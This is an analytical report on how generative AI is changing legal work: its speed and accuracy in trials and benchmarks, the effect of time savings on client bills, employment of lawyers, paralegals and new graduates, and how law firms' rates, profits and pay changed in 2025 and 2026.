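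The students who reviewed the assistant's work spent about 37 seconds on each requirement and raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. But they caught most of the assistant's mistakes, which is a reason for a court short of staff to keep human reviewers even if it is tempted to drop them. The reviewers also sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unaided students got right.

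How a tool presents its answer also affects how much time it saves. Worledge and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which 206 law students read legal complaints. AI highlighting cut reading time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries alone saved no time and did not improve the work. Highlights take readers straight to the text, while readers who don't trust a summary still have to read the document.

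These files are much smaller than a corporate lawsuit's. Answering seven questions about 55 pages is easier than finding every relevant email among three million, so the results do not apply directly to large-scale document review.

### Tests of AI working alone

Trials with people take so long that the AI tested is usually out of date by the time the results appear, as Midwest Frontier AI points out. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme, are quicker to repeat with each new model.

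Scores on legal tasks depend heavily on how the tasks are marked. For example, a contract review might be marked against 20 criteria, such as spotting an unlimited liability clause. An AI that meets 19 of them scores 95% under partial credit but fails under all-pass scoring, which requires it to meet every one. If an AI meets each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, it passes only 36% of such tasks in full (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). At 99%, it passes 82%. All-pass scores can therefore stay low for a long time as AI improves, then climb quickly.

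Zhang and colleagues collected the best reported scores on six legal benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Who makes it | Scoring | Earlier score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | A group of academics and lawyers | Share of answers correct | 64% (early 2023) | 89% (October 2026) |
| Legal Research Bench | Vals AI | All-pass | 48% (July 2026) | 55% (October 2026) |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | Harvey | All-pass | 7% (May 2026) | 25% (October 2026) |
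| ContractBench | Ivo and micro1 | Partial credit | – | 58% (October 2026) |
| LegalReasonBench | micro1 | Partial credit | – | 51% (October 2026) |
| RedlineBench | Crosby and micro1 | Partial credit | – | 50% (June 2026) |

LegalBench tests mostly short questions of legal reasoning, and a score of 89% leaves little room for progress. Harvey's benchmark tests models on whole pieces of legal work, and the share that the best model completed in full more than tripled in five months. In a separate June run of that benchmark, the best model without special legal software met about 83% of the individual criteria, with averages from about 75% to 91% across 24 areas of law. On LegalReasonBench, no model met every criterion on any matter.

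The two kinds of score matter to different buyers. A client who wants to use the AI's work without a lawyer needs the all-pass figure, because one missed deadline or liability clause can cost more than the lawyer would have. Lawyers who plan to correct the draft can benefit a lot from one that meets 83% of the criteria, but they will not save 83% of their time, because they still have to check the draft to find which criteria it missed.

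Several of the benchmark makers have a commercial interest in the results. Harvey sells legal AI, and a benchmark that general-purpose models usually fail makes a specialist product look more necessary. Ivo sells contract-review software, Crosby is a law firm built around AI, and Zhang and colleagues work for micro1. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran the October evaluation of Harvey's benchmark, which gives some protection against a vendor grading its own work.

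Some tests also have lawyers do the same tasks. In Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report*, Harvey's assistant matched or beat the lawyers on five tasks. It scored 94.8% on answering questions about documents and matched the lawyers' 80.2% on putting events in order. Thomson Reuters entered CoCounsel in only four tasks, where it beat the lawyers by more than ten points on average. Vendors that can choose their tasks will probably pick those their products do well. The fastest products answered in under a minute, according to LawSites' *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025).

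LawSites' *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) reports a test in which lawyers took nearly 13 minutes per contract-drafting task and AI tools took seconds. Boston's *The Uncomfortable Lesson of "Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers"* describes a May 2026 study in which 16 contract-law professors compared short answers to student-style questions without knowing who had written them. In 2,918 comparisons, they chose the AI's answer over another professor's about three-quarters of the time. Answering a student's question is closer to routine legal advice than to running a case, because it involves no fact-finding or opponent.

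### From a faster task to a cheaper matter

None of these studies observes a price or a wage. They measure time, quality and the number of cases resolved, so anyone who wants to know the saving on a client's bill has to calculate it:

net hours saved = hours on assisted tasks × share of that time saved − extra checking − (chance of a serious error × hours needed to repair it)

Suppose AI helps with 50 hours of the earlier 100-hour matter at $600 an hour, since reading, writing and analysis took about half of the largest firms' hours in Remus and Levy's invoices. If it saves 30% of that time, close to what GPT-4 saved on the contract in the first student trial, the firm works 15 fewer hours.

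The students' times included their own checking before they would have handed the work to a supervisor. The supervisor still has to check the citations and the facts. Suppose this takes four hours longer than it would for an associate's unaided work, and that a serious error slips through in one matter out of 20 and takes 20 hours to repair, adding an average of one hour per matter. The net saving is then 15 − 4 − 1 = 10 hours.

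A 30% saving on the tasks amounts to a 10% saving on the matter. If the firm bills only the hours it works, the client pays $54,000 instead of $60,000. To save 40 hours, as in the economic examples, AI would have to remove 90% of the 50 hours without adding any more checking.

The client may save even less money, because AI mostly saves junior lawyers' time, while senior lawyers check the work. If the 15 hours saved were an associate's at $500 an hour, and a partner spent the five hours on checking and repair at $1,000 an hour, the client would save $7,500 but pay an extra $5,000, cutting the bill by only $2,500.

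Checking AI output can take up most of the time on a small job. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI describes revising a ten-page contract with a five-minute prompt and ten minutes of spot checks, which is quick enough to make a job worth doing that wasn't before. In the LawSites report on contract drafting, 35% of the surveyed lawyers who use AI said easier verification would do most to increase their use of it, and 21% said better accuracy would. Only 6% insisted on perfect accuracy before using a tool.

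Lawyers who don't check AI output can face personal consequences. *Will AI hold up in court?* (Roberts, 2025) describes Roberto Mata's injury suit against the airline Avianca, in which his lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. A judge fined them in 2023. Midwest Frontier AI lists later incidents, including a suspended lawyer in Colorado and a federal prosecutor in North Carolina who resigned in 2026 after reportedly using AI to catch up on a filing. Invented citations also cost the other side money, because its lawyers have to search for the cases before they can tell the court that they don't exist.

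Saving time does not always lead to more output. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) surveyed AI users in many occupations and found almost no correlation (0.008) between the time people saved on a task and the change in how much they produced. A lawyer might go home earlier or spend the saved time improving the same brief.

The nearest thing to evidence on price is an anecdote. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter that expects AI to spread slowly through legal practice, discusses a man who had a chatbot prepare a legal document and then paid a lawyer to review it. The lawyer found nothing wrong and charged a fraction of the fee for a full consultation. The newsletter expects simple work with no opposing party, such as drafting a will, to get cheaper in this way. The man kept the savings because he used the chatbot himself and paid the lawyer only for the review.

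## Employment records: lawyers, paralegals and new graduates

The experiments measure how long one person takes to do one task, while employment records show whether firms then hired fewer people or paid them differently. Forecasters have predicted job losses in law since at least 2013, and enough years have passed to check the older forecasts.

### Four forecasts and what happened next

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation. Working with a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. A statistical model trained on those labels then estimated the probability of automation for 702 occupations, using features such as how much originality, negotiation and persuasion each one needs. The estimate was 94% for paralegals and 3.5% for lawyers.

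The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Outlook Handbook* gives these figures for the years since. Pay is adjusted for inflation.

| | Jobs in 2012 | Jobs in 2024 | Median pay in 2012 | Median pay in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 759,800 | 864,800 | about $155,000 | $151,160 |
| Paralegals | 277,000 | 376,200 | about $64,000 | $61,010 |

The number of paralegals rose by 36% and the number of lawyers by 14%, the opposite of what Frey and Osborne's automation risk scores would suggest. One likely reason is that their model scored whole occupations, while software took over only some of a paralegal's tasks. They thought the high-risk jobs might be automated within a decade or two, so the forecast period has some years left.

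Median pay for lawyers and paralegals fell slightly after inflation. The median can fall without anyone taking a pay cut, because new entrants earn less. Still, these figures show no sign that employees gained financially from the time software saved them. Partners may have gained, but the figures exclude them.

Remus and Levy forecast lawyers' hours instead of jobs. They judged whether software would have a strong, moderate or light effect on each task in their invoices, and weighted the tasks by the hours billed. They estimated that hours would fall by about 13% if firms adopted all the available software at once, or about 2.5% a year if adoption were spread over five years. Total hours at large firms have instead stayed roughly stable since 2006. The forecast assumed that the amount of legal work would not change, so it could still have been right about the time each matter takes.

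Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could automate 44% of the tasks in American legal work. They assumed that AI would mostly assist workers in jobs where it could do less than half of the tasks, though people often repeat the figure as a forecast that 44% of legal jobs will disappear. The numbers of lawyers and paralegals kept rising through 2024, but most firms had barely started using the technology by then.

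The most specific forecast for law firms is in *A View of How Language Models Will Transform Law* (Fagan, 2025), which estimates that a 10% increase in lawyers' productivity would lead an average large firm to cut 300 to 400 associates and save $60 million to $120 million. The number of associates looks too high. If the amount of work stays the same, a firm whose lawyers become 10% more productive needs about 9% fewer of them. To cut 300 to 400, it would have to start with 3,300 to 4,400, and very few firms in the world employ that many lawyers of any rank.

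Law firms' workload has grown so far, with the average firm in the Thomson Reuters data working 1.9% more hours in 2025. Fagan expects AI to create legal work at first, in disputes over who owns data and who is liable for a model's mistakes, and to reduce the number of lawyers only later.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has lowered its growth projections for paralegals and lawyers. It once projected that paralegal jobs would grow by 17% between 2012 and 2022. In 2025 it projected almost no growth between 2024 and 2034, partly because AI should let each paralegal do more. Its ten-year projection for lawyers dropped from 10% to 4%. Lawyers have not moved to client companies in large numbers. Zhang and colleagues found that 29.0% of privately employed lawyers worked outside the legal industry in 2024, compared with 28.7% in 2019.

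### New law graduates

If firms needed fewer juniors, new graduates would probably be the first to notice. The National Association for Law Placement (NALP) surveys American law graduates ten months after they finish. Hall (2026) reports in *The Law Graduate Reality Check Shows Record Numbers, Fewer Jobs* that 92.8% of the class of 2025 had jobs when surveyed, a rate only the previous class has beaten. A record 84.6% had jobs that require a licence to practise, and the median starting salary reached $100,000 for the first time.

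The class also shrank by 7.0%, to 36,206, and about 2,700 fewer graduates found work, a drop of about 7.4%. The class and the number of jobs fell by nearly the same number of people, but the jobs fell by a larger percentage, so the employment rate slipped. Hall writes that the class shrank faster than the number of jobs, but in that case the rate would not have slipped.

When more than nine in ten graduates find a job, a smaller class will fill fewer jobs even if demand is unchanged, so a fall in the number of employed graduates does not prove that employers wanted fewer. James Leipold, NALP's former executive director, thinks a bigger class would have had considerably weaker employment results. The classes that entered law school from 2024 onwards are larger, so they will be a better test of demand.

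We can also learn little from these results about the effect of the newest AI, because large American firms recruit so early. Most of their new associates come from their own summer programmes. A student who spent the summer of 2024 at a firm typically got that place in 2023 and started work in the autumn of 2025. GPT-4 was therefore new when the firm decided how many juniors it wanted. If partners have since decided they want fewer, summer intakes will shrink a year or more before the NALP employment rate falls.

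### Firms that name AI as the reason

MinterEllison, one of Australia's largest law firms, cut its 2025–26 graduate intake from more than 100 to 72 and gave AI as a reason, according to LawFuel's *MinterEllison Slashing Graduate Jobs* (2026). Other Australian firms that hired fewer graduates blamed seasonal variation or too much hiring after the pandemic.

For 72 graduates to do the work of 100, each has to produce 39% more. The time saved in the student trials is equivalent to about 23% more output with GPT-4, and 50% to 130% more on most tasks with newer tools. Current software could therefore make the cut possible if graduates spend most of their time on tasks like those in the trials and the firm finds no extra work for them.

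A firm may also hire fewer graduates because of what it expects AI to do. Graduates who have not started yet are the easiest to cut, because the firm owes them no redundancy pay and no client relies on them. If the partners turn out to be wrong about AI, they can hire experienced lawyers later.

Citing AI sounds better for a firm than admitting that work is short or that last year's intake was too big. But a firm that says software now does its graduates' work gives clients a reason to ask why they still pay for graduates, and it may put off good applicants. MinterEllison's explanation is more believable because it could hurt the firm in these ways, but outsiders can't tell how much of the cut is due to AI without figures on the firm's hours and workload.

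Some international firms have cut business-services staff, who work in areas such as marketing, finance and IT. In November 2025 Clifford Chance moved to cut about 50 of these jobs in London, roughly a tenth of the total, partly because of AI and partly because it was shifting work to cheaper offices abroad. In February 2026 Baker McKenzie announced hundreds of similar cuts across its offices and listed its use of AI among the reasons. It is almost impossible to separate the effects of automation and offshoring when a firm does both to the same jobs in the same year.

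Whatever the cause, partners gain more directly from these cuts than from cutting associates, because a firm doesn't bill clients for its marketing or payroll staff. The salaries it saves add to profit until competition forces prices down.

### What payroll records show

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs the payroll for companies with more than 26 million American workers. They followed a fixed set of firms, which together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up, using ratings from an earlier study.

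Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while in the other three groups it grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap. Firms hired fewer young people for these jobs but did not lose more of them, and base pay hardly changed. The pay data exclude bonuses, which make up a good part of an associate's income at many large firms.

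Brynjolfsson and colleagues publish no separate result for legal jobs. Paralegals and legal secretaries fall in the most exposed fifth of occupations, and lawyers in the second most exposed fifth. Few American lawyers are under 26, because most spend four years at college and three at law school. The 19% figure may describe young paralegals and secretaries, but it is almost no evidence about associates. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the figures every month, has charts for software developers, customer service staff, stock clerks and home health aides, but none for legal occupations.

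Junior associates are more likely to be in the 26-to-30 group, where the gap is smaller. Employment in the second most exposed fifth, which also includes financial analysts and sales managers, grew 6.4 percentage points less than in the least exposed fifth. After the researchers adjusted for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation, the estimate stayed about the same size but became too imprecise to rule out no difference. ADP Research reported that in July 2026, employment of 26- to 30-year-olds was 2.1% lower than a year earlier in highly exposed jobs and 1.8% higher in the least exposed jobs.

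Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused them. There are good reasons for the caution:

- Allowing for education halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths for the youngest workers, from 18 points to 9. AI may be good at exactly what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment hides some of its effect. Or the market for graduates may have weakened for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.
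- Exposed jobs boomed in 2020. Young workers in them have since lost about 30 points relative to the least exposed, but the first 13 of those points only reversed the boom.
- Between 2022 and 2024 the gap in the ADP data was about 13 points, against about 2 in a large government household survey. The two sources nearly agree, at 23 and 21 points, for professional, information and financial services taken together, and law firms belong to that group.

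The evidence on college graduates in general is also mixed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that employment was initially 5 percentage points lower, and earnings 13% lower, among new graduates with the most AI-exposed majors, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026. Both findings can be true because a graduate who takes a worse job is not unemployed. Neither study covers law graduates, who compete for jobs that require a licence.

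A stronger test is whether the firms that adopted AI are the ones that stopped hiring juniors. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reviews studies of this question, and their results also differ. One American study links adoption to slower junior hiring, while another finds that firms using the coding assistant Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers. The third main study of this kind is from Denmark and includes lawyers.

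### How much of the time saved reached Danish pay

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI chatbots, including legal professionals. In late 2024 they invited 115,000 people, and 25,000 responded, from 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings, hours and occupation. The researchers could then compare the pay of chatbot users with that of similar non-users, before and after ChatGPT appeared.

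They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and their estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2%. The result held for people who used chatbots every day and for those who reported large time savings. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect on its own, but each has far fewer people than the whole sample, so they could have missed a modest change in lawyers' pay.

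In an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated that workers saved 3% of their time on average, and ruled out an effect on earnings larger than 1%. A 3% saving is a little over an hour in a 37-hour week. If workers had received the full value of the time saved, their pay would have risen by about 3%, so they received at most a third of it.

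Employers probably got some of the remaining benefit, since 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. In a law firm that bills by the hour, that work adds to partners' profit if clients pay for it, and gives clients a better service at no extra charge if they don't.

Chatbot users were also more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. Users were especially likely to move into IT support and office jobs, which need no formal qualification. A Danish office clerk can't become a lawyer this way without a law degree.

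Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark too, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that workplaces that encouraged chatbots hired and lost young people at the same rates as those that did not. This is evidence against AI having caused the decline up to then, but it does not rule out that firms without AI cut hiring because they expected to have it soon.

The records end in December 2024, when workers were using chatbots that answered questions and drafted text. AI has since become much better at completing whole pieces of legal work. Danish workplaces may also differ from large American law firms, where partners can raise an associate's bonus or dismiss the associate at short notice.

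### Who pays to train the next partners

Law firms have long trained junior lawyers on work that clients pay for. An associate drafts a contract, a partner corrects it, and the client pays for both people's time. The client pays more than the draft alone is worth, and the associate learns from the corrections. After some years associates can supervise others, and a few become partners. If AI writes the first draft, associates lose that practice, though clients no longer pay for their drafting time.

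The associate from the first section is an example of how this could affect a firm. The associate costs $550,000 a year and brings in $770,400 from 1,800 hours, a profit of $220,400. Suppose AI does half of the associate's work in the first two years and the firm has no other billable work to replace it. The firm would then collect $385,200 and lose $164,800 in each of those years. From the third year, the associate would be experienced enough to be fully busy, and the firm would again earn $220,400 a year.

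An associate who stays five years brings the firm a total profit of $331,600, while one who leaves after three has cost it $109,200. A rival can offer that third-year a raise and get a trained lawyer without paying for the training. Every firm therefore has a reason to train fewer juniors and hire from the others, which can't work if they all do it. Garicano has called this "the AI Becker problem", after the economist Gary Becker, who showed that employers are reluctant to pay for skills that workers can take elsewhere.

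The problem is more serious if AI takes over work that taught juniors a lot. Document review probably taught them little after the first few weeks, and firms had passed most of it to contract lawyers without any obvious shortage of partners later. Research memos and first drafts teach more, because partners' corrections show juniors what matters, and software has only recently begun to do that work. Ide reads the early employment data as more consistent with AI displacing juniors than with growth that makes up for it. A shortage of experienced lawyers would take about a decade to appear, so no data can confirm one yet.

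Someone else could pay for the training. Clients could keep paying for junior hours they no longer need, but some large companies refused to pay for first-year associates well before AI. Juniors could accept lower salaries in return for being taught, as apprentices traditionally did, though record starting pay suggests that firms are not asking them to. Law schools could teach more practical work, which students would pay for. A firm that charges a fixed fee has the most freedom to train juniors, because the client pays for the result and the firm can let a junior spend as long on the work as the firm likes.

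First-year associates at Ropes & Gray, a large American firm, can spend about 20% of their annual hours target on AI training and experiments, according to LawFuel's *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI* (2026). The hours count towards the target, but the firm doesn't charge clients for them, so the partners bear the cost. On a target of 1,900 hours this comes to 380, which LawFuel rounds up to 400. Trainees and junior lawyers in the firm's European offices can now also take part.

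At the $500 rate and 85.6% collection rate in the example, each first-year's 380 hours are worth about $163,000. The true cost is lower if the firm would have written off much of that time or had too little work to fill it. Partners also benefit, because 25 teams of summer and first-year associates built AI tools for real tasks in a competition, and the firm intends to use the results throughout its offices.

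The scheme teaches juniors to use and build AI tools, which is a different skill from spotting weak clauses in a contract. It could help with both skills if the associates check the software's drafts closely enough to learn from its mistakes. Junior accountants tended to accept doubtful answers from software, so the associates are unlikely to check that closely unless a senior lawyer goes through the work with them. That supervision is expensive because a partner's hour costs more than a junior's.

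Firms may also decide they need fewer successors. David Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, says that firms are racing to "extract the knowledge of their lawyers" and build it into AI tools, according to Axios' *AI Threatens Big Law's Talent Pipeline* (2026). Knowledge that a partner used to pass on to an associate, who could take it to another firm, would then be stored in software the firm owns. Fagan expects clients who rely on such software to stay when their partner leaves. That would strengthen the firm against its partners, who can currently demand a larger share of the profit by threatening to leave with their clients.

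## Law firm accounts: hours, rates, profits and pay

American law firms have become much more profitable since generative AI arrived, but their lawyers are billing more hours, and most of the extra money has come from higher rates. The accounts therefore show that partners did well, but not how much of their gain came from time that software saved.

Most of the figures come from Thomson Reuters, which published its January 2026 report with a research centre at Georgetown University's law school. Thomson Reuters sells software to law firms, so its figures on hours and rates are more reliable than its advice on technology. It sorts firms by revenue into the Am Law 100 (the 100 highest-earning American firms), the Second Hundred, and midsize firms, which rank below the top 200.

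### More money from nearly the same hours

Profit at the average firm rose 13% in 2025. Hours rose 1.9%, or about 2.5% after adjusting for the number of working days and which weekdays they fell on. Since fees worked are hours multiplied by the worked rate, their growth can be split between the two:

share due to price = ln(1 + rate growth) ÷ [ln(1 + rate growth) + ln(1 + hours growth)]

| | Hours | Worked rate | Fees worked | Share of growth due to price |
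|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average firm, 2025 | +1.9% | +7.3% | +9.3% | 79% |
| Am Law 100, 2025 | +0.1% | +9.3% | +9.4% | 99% |
| Average firm, fourth quarter of 2025 | +3.3% | +7.1% | +10.6% | 68% |
| Average firm, first quarter of 2026 | +2.7% | +7.0% | +9.9% | 72% |

The figures in the quarterly rows come from Thomson Reuters' *2025 Q4 Law Firm Financial Index* (2026) and Thomson Reuters Institute's *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026), which compare each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier.

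The Am Law 100's total revenue rose 13.0% in 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues, who combine revenue figures from *The American Lawyer* with Thomson Reuters' data on hours. Growth in hours and rates accounts for a rise of only 9.4%, which leaves a further rise of about 3.3% unexplained. The revenue figure covers all 100 firms, including their foreign offices and their fixed and contingent fees, while the hours come from only 50 of them. Any extra profit that these firms made by doing fixed-fee work faster would be part of the unexplained rise, along with the effects of everything else that hours and rates leave out.

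US law firm revenue kept growing in 2026, rising 12.4% in the first half of the year, according to LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026) and Law360's *Firm Revenue Climbs 12.4% In First Half Of 2026*, which seem to draw on the same survey. LawFuel attributes the growth to higher rates and AI-related work, and reports that collections slowed. AI-related work presumably means advising clients who build or buy AI. If so, lawyers earn this income whether or not AI saves them time.

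In mid-2026, hours were on course for their strongest year since 2021, according to Thomson Reuters Institute's *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026). Thomson Reuters had forecast in January that they would be shrinking by then. For the third quarter, Zhang and colleagues report hours for only four practice areas. Demand for litigation and employment work stayed strong, tax recovered from a weak period and intellectual property was roughly flat.

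If AI were already removing many billable hours, hours should have fallen most in the areas of law where it performs best. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing Thomson Reuters' data on hours with one model's scores on Harvey's benchmark. The model did best on patents and tax, where hours did fall, but mostly before 2022. Its scores correlated more strongly with the changes in hours up to 2022 (−0.65) than with those from 2022 to 2025 (−0.36). The test is weak because it covers only eight practice areas and the scores all lie between 80% and 86%.

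Total hours can also hold steady when the same work takes less time, if clients bring more matters or lawyers do more work on each one. The industry's "productivity" measure doesn't show whether work is getting faster because it counts billable hours per lawyer, which fell 0.4% in the first quarter of 2026.

### How clients can pay less when every firm charges more

Thomson Reuters reports that clients paid less per hour on average for legal services in 2025 than in 2024, although the average firm's worked rate rose 7.3%. It attributes this to "mobile demand", its term for work that clients move from premium firms to cheaper ones. The average standard rate, the list price before discounts, passed $1,000 an hour at Am Law 100 firms in 2025 and was around $600 elsewhere.

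Suppose a company buys 100 hours of legal work a year and moves 15 of them to a cheaper firm.

| | Hours, first year | Rate, first year | Hours, second year | Rate, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premium firm | 50 | $1,000 | 35 | $1,090 |
| Cheaper firm | 50 | $600 | 65 | $642 |
| Total or average | 100 | $800 | 100 | $799 |

The premium firm raised its rate by 9% and the cheaper firm by 7%, yet the company pays slightly less per hour than before because it moved 15 hours of work to the cheaper firm. Without that move, its average rate would have risen to $866. The move saves about $6,700, although the company may lose some quality on those 15 hours.

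The published hours shifted much less than this. Suppose premium and cheaper firms start with equal hours, and the premium firms' hours then stay flat while the cheaper firms' hours grow by 5%, close to the growth midsize firms reported for the second half of 2025. At the same new rates, the average price rises from $800 to about $861, so movement between these groups of firms cannot explain a fall in what clients paid per hour. Either clients also used firms too small for Thomson Reuters' sample, or cheaper lawyers within the same firms did more of the work, or the companies behind the spending figure are not typical of the firms' clients.

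Mobile demand was already prominent in 2022 and 2023, before most law firms used generative AI. It may also be weakening. Midsize firms slowed their rate increases from 6.0% in 2025 to 5.3% in the first quarter of 2026, but their hours then grew more slowly than those of the top 200 firms. The Thomson Reuters Institute suggests that midsize firms may have done this to attract price-conscious clients. If so, the strategy has not worked.

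### Why rates rose so fast

There are at least five explanations for the record rate increases, and AI is only one of them.

Part of the increase in rates may come from private equity funds, which buy and sell companies and pay very high fees for legal work. The largest firms have concentrated on these deals, which raises their average rate even if they charge no more for anything else. Some of their successful partners in other fields have moved to smaller firms, which can then charge more too. Thomson Reuters finds that fewer than a third of partners who change firms bring all their clients and whole team, so these moves probably explain only part of the increase at smaller firms.

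Firms may also have been catching up with inflation, which overtook their rate increases in 2022. According to Thomson Reuters' *Law firm rates in 2026* (2025), rates rose two or three times as fast as prices between 2007 and 2019, though the company's January 2026 report puts the lead at only about one percentage point a year. Increases should slow once firms have caught up, but at the largest firms they sped up, from 9.3% in 2025 to 9.8% in the first quarter of 2026, when inflation had been running at around 3%.

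In 2025, the largest firms raised rates the most but had almost no growth in hours, while midsize firms raised rates the least and had the strongest growth in hours for much of the year. This suggests that the extra legal work created by new tariffs and sudden changes in federal policy was not the main cause of the rate increases, since rates should then have risen fastest where hours did.

That pattern fits client selection better. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a premium firm that loses its price-sensitive work charges its remaining clients more. A change in the mix of matters would explain the pattern equally well.

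AI could raise rates if lawyers did more valuable work in each hour and clients agreed to pay for it. Thomson Reuters found that firm leaders were worried about having to prove they were still worth their current rates, and were not arguing that AI justified higher ones. The rate increases began in 2021, before ChatGPT appeared, so AI did not start them, although it may have helped firms sustain them.

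Firms do not publish what they charge the same client for the same kind of matter over several years, which would be the best evidence for choosing between these explanations. A 7.3% rate increase cancels out a 6.8% cut in hours, since 1 ÷ 1.073 is 0.932. If a 100-hour matter now takes 93 hours and costs the client the same as before, the firm has kept the value of the time saved. If it still takes 100 hours, AI had nothing to do with the increase. Invoices could also show whether rates rose as much for clients who forbid AI as for those who allow it.

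Rates have not risen everywhere. At the firms ranked 151 to 200, the average associate rate fell 10.2% in 2026, from $434 an hour to $390, according to ComplexDiscovery's *One Benchmark, Three Directions*, which uses billing data from Wolters Kluwer, another seller of legal software. The drop was mostly in corporate and real estate work, although rates for corporate work as a whole rose 9.9%. The drop is consistent with clients refusing to pay full price for junior work that software can do, but *2026 Rate Reality* suggests staff turnover as a possible cause. If juniors replaced senior associates who left, the average rate would fall even if no one charged less.

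### How firms divided the extra money

An example firm built from Thomson Reuters' averages shows roughly where the extra revenue of 2025 went. The firm starts with revenue of $100 million and spends 32% of it on pay and benefits for lawyers and others who bill their time, a cost that rose 8.2%. Overhead, meaning all other costs from rent to software, rose about 7.3%, because it grew 4.3% per lawyer and the number of lawyers grew 2.9%. Thomson Reuters does not give overhead as a share of revenue, so the example sets it at 37%, the level at which profit grows by about 13%. The example also assumes that revenue grew as fast as fees worked.

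| | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100.0 million | $109.3 million | $9.3 million |
| Pay of lawyers and other billing staff | $32.0 million | $34.6 million | $2.6 million |
| Overhead | $37.0 million | $39.7 million | $2.7 million |
| Profit for equity partners | $31.0 million | $35.0 million | $4.0 million |

Equity partners received 43% of the extra revenue, compared with 31% of the initial revenue. Employed lawyers and other billing staff received 28% of the extra revenue, and about a third of that paid for new hires rather than raises.

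Spending per associate rose 3.8%, and pay for everyone else rose 4.9%. After 2.9% inflation, associates were less than 1% better off. Fees worked per lawyer rose about 6.3% over the same period, so associates' pay grew more slowly than what clients were charged for each lawyer. The average lawyer billed about 1% fewer hours because firms hired faster than the work grew.

The way large American firms pay associates makes it hard for associates to benefit from working faster. Most firms use a common salary scale based on years of experience, and when one leading firm raises it the others usually follow. Many also pay a year-end bonus to associates who bill a minimum number of hours. An associate who uses AI to finish a brief in half the time earns the same salary, and could miss the bonus if no other work comes in. Associates as a group would gain if firms competed harder to hire them, and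 pay per lawyer did rise about 5% in early 2026, a little faster than before.

Associates have been taking on more of the work. In the second quarter of 2026 their hours rose solidly, and those of non-equity partners, who have the title but little or no share of the profits, rose even more. Equity partners' hours fell. According to Thomson Reuters Institute, the ratio of non-equity partners' hours to equity partners' hours reached its highest level since late 2018. The institute thinks firms are deliberately structured this way, with fewer equity partners and a larger, busier group below them. This matches Garicano's model, in which each partner can support more juniors when the juniors are better equipped. But firms were aiming for high leverage, meaning many lawyers per equity partner, long before AI, so the trend alone is not evidence that software caused it.

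Profit per equity partner can grow faster than total profit if firms limit the number of owners. If a firm's profit rises 13% while the number of equity partners falls from 100 to 98, profit per equity partner rises about 15%. The largest firms have gained the most on every measure.

| | Growth in worked rate, 2025 | Growth in profit per lawyer, 2019 to November 2025 | Growth in technology and knowledge spending per lawyer, year to early 2026 |
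|---|---|---|---|
| Am Law 100 | 9.3% | 53.7% | 8.4% |
| Second Hundred | about 7% | 39.0% | 8.0% |
| Midsize | 6.0% | 25.5% | 6.2% |

The profit figures are not adjusted for inflation. Midsize firms hired at high cost just before demand weakened, and did not return to their 2021 peak until 2025. Outsiders depend on what firms choose to disclose. Stanley (2026), in *Kirkland already won the financial arms race*, asks why the most profitable firms should keep publishing their results when everyone already knows they lead.

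Law firms have kept hiring lawyers while spending more on technology, so for now AI is an extra cost on top of the payroll. Technology spending rose 9.7% in 2025, and spending on knowledge management (organising a firm's documents and expertise so that lawyers can reuse them) rose 10.5%. Knowledge management spending is up 37.2% since 2021, according to LawFuel's *BigLaw Spent a Fortune on AI. It Still Bills by the Hour* (2026). Combined spending on the two, including pay for the staff who run them, rose 10.6% in the first quarter of 2026. Expenses rose so fast that quarter that Thomson Reuters' index of the pressures on profit only reached its 20-year average, despite large rate increases. In the second quarter, profit per lawyer again grew faster than revenue.

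### What large firms plan to do with the savings

The ten large firms interviewed by the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession expected to share the gains from AI with their clients, but could not say exactly how. None planned to charge clients directly for its AI spending. One interviewee expected the increased value to be "captured/built into higher rates", so clients would pay for the software indirectly.

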